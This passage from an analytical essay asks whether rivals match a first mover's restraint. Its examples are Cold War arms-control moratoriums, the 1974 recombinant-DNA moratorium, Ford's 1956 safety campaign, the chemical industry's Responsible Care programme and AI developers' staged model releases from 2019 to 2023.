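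Etzioni thought the exchange stalled that autumn because Washington stopped making new offers, not because Moscow stopped responding. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the administration worried that the public expected too much.

The sequence fits Etzioni's theory, but much of it had begun before the speech. Kennedy announced in the speech that the three powers had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. American officials had consulted the Soviets informally beforehand. The two governments had been discussing the communications line for months, and in August 1962 the West had offered a treaty limited to the same three environments.

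Kennedy also gave up very little. Neither side had tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962, and both remained free to test underground, so the Soviet Union could match the halt without changing what it was doing. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive material that other countries could detect, so neither side had to rely much on trust.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown both leaders how close they could come to nuclear war, and fallout endangered both countries. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which was determined to test a nuclear bomb, and Wang (2020) describes how the treaty made that quarrel worse. It is therefore hard to tell whether Khrushchev was responding to Kennedy or had already decided that he could get more from the United States than from China.

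A further objection is that both sides kept developing nuclear weapons under the treaty. The National Security Archive (2003) calls the end of superpower tests in the atmosphere a public health success, but says the treaty also made underground testing routine. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, intensified underground testing helped the military perfect missile defences and missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

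Kennedy's halt probably helped with the timing and mood of the talks, but the evidence does not show that it changed what Moscow was willing to accept.

### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium, 1985–1987

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and invited the United States to join it. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, although the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, more than 18 months after it had stopped and three weeks after the first American test of that year.

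The Soviet Union carried out 27 nuclear tests in 1984, none in 1986 and 23 in 1987. The United States carried out 18 in 1984, 17 in 1985 and 14 in 1986. American testing did not speed up, so the United States came closer to ignoring the Soviet pause than to exploiting it. It still gained on the Soviet Union, because it kept collecting test data while Soviet weapons designers collected none.

The United States could tell fairly well whether the Soviet Union was keeping to its pause, because seismometers abroad can detect all but the smallest underground explosions. In July 1986, the Soviet Union let American scientists from a private environmental group set up instruments near its main test site. The Reagan administration argued that smaller tests might still go undetected. It also said that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests before stopping, so it would sacrifice little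 by pausing.

The administration had other reasons for refusing besides those doubts. It said it needed tests to keep existing warheads reliable and to develop new ones, and it was also testing ideas for missile defence. Better verification would not have removed those reasons, and a rival that wants to continue an activity has little reason to match another state's restraint, even when it can verify it.

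The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing had some effect on American politics. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding most tests for a year if the Soviet Union accepted monitoring and continued its own restraint. The House dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991 with a one-year moratorium. This time, Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American testing a year later, against President Bush's wishes. The United States could detect Soviet tests in both periods, but by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress saw much less need for new warheads.

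### The withdrawals of 1991

Gorbachev's second moratorium was part of his answer to a much larger American step. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. In normal circumstances, its surface ships and attack submarines would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that limiting the pledge to normal circumstances implicitly allowed the Navy to take these weapons back to sea in a crisis.

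Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later (Klotz, Koch and Miller, *Unfinished Business*, 2011). He promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, among other weapons. Both presidents also took their strategic bombers off alert. These were the largest reciprocal steps of the six cases. The American nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994 (Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, 2018), although some of that decline began before the announcement and other cuts contributed to it.

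Moscow was probably answering Washington, since it replied quickly, Bush had publicly asked for comparable steps, and Gorbachev's measures closely followed his. The speed also suggests that Moscow found the request easy to accept. Communist rule in Eastern Europe had ended, so many of the American weapons in Germany could reach only countries the United States no longer wanted to threaten. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup in August, and Moscow wanted to collect its scattered warheads before they ended up in newly independent states. Sokov and Potter argue in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that saving money mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington.

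Neither side could properly check the other's reductions. Corin describes the promises as politically binding but not legally binding or verifiable. The two governments began talks on helping Washington track the Soviet cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks*. Gorbachev had also proposed a legally binding, verifiable treaty, but Washington was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, and without a data exchange, Russia had no agreed way to prove that it had.

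Sokov and Potter describe this as a trade-off between speed and durability. A treaty might have taken years, during which warheads would have stayed in unstable places. Both governments wanted to get rid of most of these weapons anyway, so they needed inspectors less than two rivals tempted to keep theirs would have.

### Biological weapons and a secret programme

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, keeping only defensive research. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that poorer states would copy the American weapons, because germs are much cheaper to produce than nuclear bombs.

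Publicly, the Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate. It had wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

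The Soviet Union then greatly enlarged its programme. Around 1973, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while developing weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the illegal programme only in 1992.

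Soviet leaders may not have thought they were exploiting American restraint. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and thought they were keeping up with a hidden American programme. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence reinforced this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of such a programme. Soviet scientists also had a professional interest in funding for the work, since advances in genetics promised new kinds of weapons.

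The United States made some of its restraint visible by destroying its stockpile and turning part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, over to cancer research. But showing that one laboratory had closed could not prove that no secret ones existed. Soviet officials knew how easily they could hide their own work and assumed that the Americans were doing the same.

After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them but gave up nothing and expanded its own programme. Western officials who looked only at the treaty would have concluded that Nixon's example had worked. It is less clear whether his decision caused the expansion, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might have enlarged its programme anyway.

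### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021, Russia fired a missile at one of its old satellites and created more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). Some of the debris passed close to the International Space Station, where seven people, including two Russian cosmonauts, had to take shelter. On 18 April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites from land, sea or air.

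The United States gave up little by promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The promise formalised an implicit American policy dating from 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The United States can still develop the missiles, fire them at an empty point in space and use them in war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that tests of missile defences already show whether the technology works, because a satellite follows a predictable path and is easier to hit than a missile. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) says the United States depends heavily on satellites and has an unusually large interest in limiting debris.

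Other countries can check this pledge more easily than most promises of restraint. A destructive test leaves debris that many of them can track, and nobody disputes who fired the missile. American officials called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

Canada and New Zealand were the first to follow the American moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Seven more countries joined by the end of 2022, and the total was 37 by January 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. But only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever carried out such a test. The countries that followed had no testing to give up, so they endorsed the American step more than they matched it. Their support may still make future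 tests more embarrassing.

China, Russia and India, the three states that could have matched the American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, have not joined it. In December 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to refrain from these tests. China and Russia voted against and India abstained (SpaceNews, 2023). One problem is that missile defence interceptors can also hit satellites, so a rule against testing does not limit the American capability that worries China and Russia. The United States also cited Chinese and Russian tests when it made its pledge, but not its own or India's.

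None of the three is known to have carried out a destructive test in the four years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that they were quietly reciprocating. They carried out three such tests between January 2007 and April 2022, or about one every five years. At that rate, a four-year gap would occur by chance about 45% of the time. Weapons development has also continued. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* examines reports that China may have a new interceptor.

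Russia had already made a first move of its own in 2004, when it promised not to be the first to put weapons in space. By October 2025, 37 countries had made that pledge. The United States has not joined, and the Secure World Foundation points out that the Soviet Union had tested weapons in orbit decades earlier and that Russia may have done so again since 2017. The United States and Russia have each proposed a limit that would restrict the other side more than itself, and neither has accepted the other's proposal.

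Wider agreement became less likely in September 2026, when the United States confirmed that it had weapons in orbit. Its pledge does not forbid them. CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that China warned against turning space into a battlefield. On 24 November, China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba called for a binding treaty against weapons in space and said that voluntary confidence-building measures could not replace one, according to Tehran Times' *Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemn any move to weaponize*.

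### Statistical studies of superpower reciprocity

Statistical studies can include thousands of ordinary gestures, not just the dramatic ones that case studies concentrate on. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over several decades of the Cold War. They used datasets, built largely from news reports, in which researchers had scored each government's actions towards another on a scale from hostile to friendly. They examined how well each government's behaviour could be predicted from its own past behaviour and that of the other two.

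An invented example with two governments shows how the method works. Let U be the friendliness of American actions towards the Soviet Union in a given month and S the friendliness of Soviet actions towards the United States:

U this month = 0.5 × U last month + 0.2 × S last month

S this month = 0.5 × S last month + 0.2 × U last month

The 0.5 measures inertia, and the 0.2 measures reciprocity. If the 0.2 were negative, each side would become more hostile when the other became friendlier, as an exploiter might. Suppose the United States makes a single friendly gesture worth 10 points. The Soviet response is worth 2 points in the next month, 2 in the month after and about 1.6 in the third. The total eventually reaches about 9.5 points, so an observer who stopped watching after a month would miss most of the response.

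Goldstein and Freeman found that Washington and Moscow each tended to reciprocate both cooperation and hostility, although each also had a strong tendency to continue as before. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that a sustained series of cooperative steps was more promising than a single gesture, because it gave the other side time to overcome its inertia. This supports Osgood's advice to persist when the first step gets no response.

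The result averages over many kinds of behaviour. A friendly speech and a withdrawal of warheads both count as cooperation, and governments probably return speeches more readily than warheads. The order of events helps to separate a response from a coincidence, but it cannot rule out outside events that affected both governments at slightly different times. The data also omit anything reporters did not know about. In the 1970s, they would have included Moscow's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as cooperation but missed Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme.

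### Comparing the six cases

| First move | What it cost | Could the rival see it? | What the rival did | What else explains the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain cuts its battleship programme, 1906–1908 | £2.5 million less shipbuilding in the first cut, from a strong position | Yes | Germany refused arms talks within a year and sped up building in 1908 | Existing German plans and the chance that Dreadnought created |
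| Kennedy halts atmospheric tests, 1963 | Little, as underground tests continued | Yes | The Soviet Union also refrained and signed a treaty in eight weeks | Talks already agreed, fear of war, fallout and the quarrel with China |
| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | An arsenal of doubtful military value | Partly, but Soviet officials did not believe it | The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme | No inspections, suspicion and scientists' ambitions |
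| Gorbachev stops all nuclear tests, 1985–1987 | More than 18 months of testing | Mostly | The United States kept testing | American plans for new warheads and missile defence |
| Bush withdraws tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Thousands of weapons that had lost much of their purpose | Only in part | The Soviet Union announced similar cuts in eight days | Soviet collapse, lack of money and fear of losing control of warheads |
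| The United States forgoes destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Little, as other tests continued | Yes | 37 countries joined by 2025, but not China, Russia or India | Dispute over missile defence and weapons in orbit |

Rivals clearly matched the first mover's restraint in two of these six cases, but that share can't be used to estimate how often restraint works. The cases are famous because they led to a treaty, a betrayal or an arms race, while a small act of restraint that a rival quietly ignored or copied may have left little trace.

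The likely causes of a rival's response are also hard to separate, because the visibility of the restraint, how much the first mover gave up and the rival's own interest in doing the same vary together. States tend to start by giving up what they no longer need, and a rival with similar weapons may not need them either. In 1963 and 1991, the first mover gave up little of military value, and the rival had strong reasons of its own to take a similar step. The rival may have responded to the signal, acted for its own reasons, or both.

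Visibility alone was not enough to make a rival follow, since the United States could detect most Soviet tests in 1985 and still would not stop its own. The withdrawals of 1991 show that full verification was not always necessary either. Gorbachev's two test moratoriums are the closest comparison, because he made much the same offer twice to the same country. The United States stopped testing only after the second, when it had less use for new warheads. This suggests that the rival's own interest mattered more, although the end of the Cold War changed many other things that could also explain the difference. In none of the six cases did a rival clearly give up something it still wanted because the other side had done so first.

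## How did competing firms and scientists respond to a first safety move?

In 1974, biologists around the world put off experiments they wanted to do because eleven American colleagues had stopped first and asked them to follow. This is a clearer case of matching than any of the six cases between states. Companies have responded less readily. When Ford promoted car safety in 1956, Chevrolet offered similar equipment but advertised speed. When the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code in 1989, the companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that didn't join.

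### The recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–1975

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut, so some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and it gave the task to a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University.

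The committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

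The first movers, who included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped develop the technique and gave up research of their own. They admitted that they had little data on the hazards and that their advice would delay or even end some worthwhile work. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to review the question. A laboratory that followed them therefore expected to lose several months on a narrow set of experiments and would not fall behind the leaders, who had stopped too.

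Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and Singer make the same claim in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), but they were hardly neutral, having organised the moratorium and the meeting that followed. They describe no inspections or reports from laboratories, and the claim seems to rest on the absence of any known violation.

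The absence of known violations is still some evidence that scientists complied, because they get credit for an experiment only when they publish it, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them. But someone could have worked secretly and published later. An accident might have revealed dangerous work, but biologists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant-DNA experiments with no documented hazard to public health, so a secret one would probably have left no trace.

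Even with this doubt, the moratorium is good evidence that rivals reciprocated. Berg and his colleagues wrote that several groups were planning to combine DNA from viruses, animals and bacteria, so some laboratories probably held off on work they would otherwise have done. No leading laboratory openly refused, as Joliot-Curie's did in 1939 when physicists tried to keep fission research secret.

Self-interest also helped. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalls that scientists wanted the research to continue and did not want outsiders to write the rules. They faced legal risks too. According to Time's *Doomsday*, four lawyers lectured them on their legal responsibilities when they met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

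The Asilomar meeting ended the moratorium, concluding over the objections of some prominent participants that research should resume under strict safety guidelines. Trust among colleagues therefore had to sustain the full moratorium for only seven months. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, issued official guidelines in 1976. These still banned some experiments and required secure laboratories and specially weakened organisms for others. The authorities relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

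James Watson signed the 1974 letter but came to regret the moratorium, which he later called "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. Berg thought the moratorium had won the public's trust, but he doubted the same approach would work on newer issues, partly because they often involved economic self-interest. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, although Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November.

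### Ford's safety package, 1956

Unlike Berg, Ford could lose customers. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, Ford launched a safety package in September 1955 for its 1956 models. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of a crash's force, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Buyers could add seat belts and interior padding for $25, or padding alone for $16. Ford estimated that the package could reduce crash injuries by 35% to 50%.

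Nash had installed seat belts in 1949, and Chrysler had announced optional ones in April 1955, but Ford, unlike them, made safety a main theme of its advertising. It raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. This was restraint only in the loose sense that Ford gave up the chance to spend that money promoting power and style.

Ford's main competitor, the General Motors brand Chevrolet, advertised its new model with the line "the hot one's even hotter" and publicised its racing victories. General Motors had said it would not offer seat belts but changed its mind within a few months of Ford's launch. Chevrolet sold belts and a padded dashboard as options without promoting them much, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*.

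Rivals' belts were not necessarily as good as Ford's. Early in 1956, the product-testing organisation Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets. General Motors had matched Ford's list of equipment, but buyers could not have seen the difference in quality by comparing the two lists.

Citing falling sales, Ford's managers ordered a move away from the safety theme in late January 1956, about four months after the launch, and new advertisements appeared in March. The campaigner Ralph Nader later alleged that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to stop. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure* lists this as one of several competing explanations, another being that Ford had more exciting products to promote.

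The sales figures that Ronan gives do not settle whether safety had hurt Ford.

| Share of the US car market | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford brand | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Chevrolet brand | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Ford Motor Company, all brands | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| General Motors, all brands | 50.8% | 50.8% |

People who believed that safety did not sell could point to Chevrolet's lead over Ford, which grew from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. According to Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline*, Henry Ford II, who ran the company, supposedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Nash had also found, a year after it installed seat belts in 40,000 cars, that people had used only 1,000 of them.

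But Ford's market share also rose, and its factory sales fell by 25.5% while the industry's fell by 26.6%. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year, while Ford had hardly changed the look of its cars and expected a bad year. Some Ford officials thought the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars, though nobody can check what sales would have been without it.

Orders for the optional equipment are more direct evidence of demand. Between 11% and 14% of buyers ordered seat belts, and more than 40% ordered padding. By comparison, 4% had ordered power steering in its first year and 25% an automatic transmission. Belt orders may understate demand because Ford's dealers ran short. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. In a company survey, 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford.

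These figures suggest that safety attracted a sizeable minority of buyers but could not make up for Chevrolet's new styling. Many in the industry nevertheless concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Ronan argues that the retreat delayed progress on car safety for almost ten years and caused 200,000 deaths. That number is too high, because it assumes that every car would have had belts at once and everyone would have worn them. But a first mover that gives up publicly can discourage its competitors from trying, even if it misjudged why it failed.

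### Responsible Care and its weak performers

Chemical companies had reason to act together because the public blamed all of them for the accidents of a few. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American trade group, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

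The programme covered more than 100 management practices. It required members to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check them. A board member described the association's approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether this was enough. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

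For each facility, King and Lenox added up the reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more poisonous ones. They then estimated how much a facility of that size in that branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored the facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

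Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After the programme began, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members directly with non-members, but not when they compared each company's progress before and after it joined or left, and few companies did either.

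Their figures for total emissions show a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

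King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led outsiders to put more pressure on non-members. If so, it changed the behaviour of these competitors more than that of members. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

An invented example shows why weak performers would join. Suppose membership gives any company a reputation benefit worth 10, and following the code properly costs a clean company 4 and a dirty one 15. If outsiders check, the clean company gains 6 by joining, while the dirty one would lose 5 and stays out. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, do only the paperwork for 1, and gain 9, a problem economists call adverse selection. The clean company can also save money by doing only the paperwork, which they call moral hazard.

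A dirty company may value membership more than a clean one does, because campaigners and regulators are more likely to target it. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that made companies look alike. As more weak performers join, outsiders learn less from a company's membership, and honest members benefit less from their effort.

Later research is divided over whether voluntary pollution schemes work, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). They list *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) among the studies that found such schemes counterproductive. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed plants inside and outside Responsible Care from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. They reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial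 accidents?*. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion damages their own plant, while most pollution harms other people.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Chemical companies had no such backing from a regulator, and antitrust law limited how far they could punish one another. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

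### Which case do AI developers most resemble?

| | Recombinant DNA | Ford | Responsible Care | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for ignoring the first move | Scientific credit, with products years away | Sales in the current model year | Savings on pollution control | Revenue, investment and perhaps lasting dominance |
| Number of rivals | Few laboratories with the necessary skills | Two large rivals, which with Ford had about 95% of the market | About 1,500 companies | A handful near the front |
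| Peer enforcement | Strong, through colleagues and publication | None | Weak, with no required outside checks until 2005 | Weak, though outside evaluators have begun work |
| Do customers reward safety? | There were no customers | A minority did | Little, because they could not tell members apart | Some do, but others bear much of the harm |

As in biology in 1974, some of the people who warn about AI also build it, and few organisations can do the most advanced work. But AI developers can profit from experiments they keep secret, while biologists had to publish theirs to benefit. Commercial rewards are also much closer for AI developers than they were for the biologists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026, argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

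AI developers compete for the same customers, as Ford and Chevrolet did, and can copy the visible parts of a rival's safety measures while spending little on the rest. They may have more trouble selling safety than Ford had. A seat belt protects the person who pays for it, and so does a safeguard that stops an AI agent from deleting its user's files. But when a developer delays a model that could help someone attack a power grid, it protects everyone, including competitors' customers, while its own customers wait.

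Like chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation that one company's accident can damage. They also write their own voluntary safety frameworks and do much of the checking themselves. Because there are few of them, they can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could. But unless outsiders check what each developer does, one with weak safeguards can still publish an impressive framework and benefit from the reputation of those that follow theirs.

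## Did AI developers copy or exploit one another's caution from 2019 to early 2026?

Between 2019 and early 2026, AI developers often copied one another's cautious procedures, such as releasing a model in stages or publishing a safety framework, but they rarely followed a rival in giving up anything valuable. Anthropic probably made the largest sacrifice for caution when it decided not to release a chatbot in 2022, and OpenAI released one first.

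### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of the full 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, studying the risks between releases.

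OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no language product to sell. It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

Several groups then held back their own models. In May, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2, but kept its larger versions private. Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration but withheld the large model. In August, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* says the GROVER and Hugging Face teams explicitly adopted a similar staged approach.

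These groups matched OpenAI's restraint, since they had larger models that they could have published, but they gave up little by doing so. AI21's limit on the size of model it would release would also rise whenever someone else released a bigger one. Staged release delayed publication without slowing development. Meanwhile, the chip company NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original.

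By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had come close. He announced in June that he had copied the full model and would release it on 1 July, and he invited people to change his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects his statements, he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, using free computing from Google.

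An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, but talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. Shlegeris convinced him that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. Its perplexity on one standard test, where lower is better, was 43.79, compared with 18.67 for the full GPT-2. He acknowledged that his decision was mostly symbolic.

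Two master's students at Brown University released a copy of OpenAI's model in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. The students argued that many others could do the same and that a public model would help people counter machine-written text. They adapted code from GROVER, whose developers had followed OpenAI's example by withholding a model. That code made OpenAI's model easier to copy.

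Better communication might have helped. OpenAI found it hard to ask other organisations about unpublished work, because this meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was unsure whom to approach. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers without success, but its questions were technical, so a reply might not have changed its decision.

Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that these copies had made the withholding pointless. Even after other groups released larger models, OpenAI still kept to its schedule to provide a complete test of staged release, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Critics also suspected that the withholding was a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum's *For Centuries, People Dreamed of a Machine That Can Produce Language* reports that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the model's power and breaking the field's custom of sharing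 its work.

The episode is fair evidence that developers will copy a cautious procedure when little money is at stake. It is weaker evidence of what they do when withholding a model is expensive. Developers also often had other reasons for withholding later models. OpenAI kept GPT-3 private in 2020 and sold access to it, which protected its business as well as the public. Staged release also depends on keeping the model secure. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developers began offering limited access in 2022, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

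### The chatbot Anthropic kept back, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. The company explained this decision only later, so competitors had no public commitment to match. But they knew Anthropic could build a chatbot, because its researchers had published work on one in April 2022.

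OpenAI had similar projects and was considering a March 2023 launch for an assistant, alongside its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to prepare a chatbot as quickly as possible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, more than three months before the date it had considered.

OpenAI therefore brought a launch forward because of what a competitor was doing, but it may have been responding to Anthropic's capability without knowing about its restraint. The rumours were about a rival product, and they may have led Altman to expect that Anthropic was about to release it. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* quotes an account of the launch in which he was "hoping to beat a competitor to market". If that is right, the early launch resembles exploitation but fits the spur effect, in which news that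 a rival is close makes a developer hurry.

A public promise to hold back might have removed this reason to hurry, but OpenAI might also have taken it as a sign that the market was open. The stronger effect would have depended on whether Altman mainly feared coming second or wanted to come first, which is unclear from the published accounts.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT was already widely known by then, and Anthropic had lost the chance to be first, although nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have been as popular.

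Hardly anyone expected the loss to be so large. Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. If Anthropic's leaders made similar guesses, they expected to give up much less than they did. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the person making it expects the loss, so ChatGPT's success makes Anthropic's decision look like stronger evidence of its motives than it was.

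Like Anthropic, Google held back a chatbot until another company launched one. It had kept LaMDA from the general public, partly because it feared that false answers would damage its reputation. After ChatGPT's success, Google announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023, within a day of Microsoft announcing one for its Bing search engine.

### How *Decoding Intentions* read the decision

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. It examines how governments and companies can use costly signals to make their intentions about AI believable. Its example from industry compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

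Imbrie, Daniels and Toner say that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. They treat the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept losing potential business while it waited. In their view, the earlier launch of ChatGPT overshadowed the signal of caution OpenAI sent by publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks.

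Treating the delay as a signal has two problems. Anthropic did not publicise it at the time, so it could not reassure OpenAI when that would have mattered most. The report's account of Anthropic's motive is also an inference made afterwards, largely from the company's own explanation. The report acknowledges that companies can signal things unintentionally and may see costs differently from governments.

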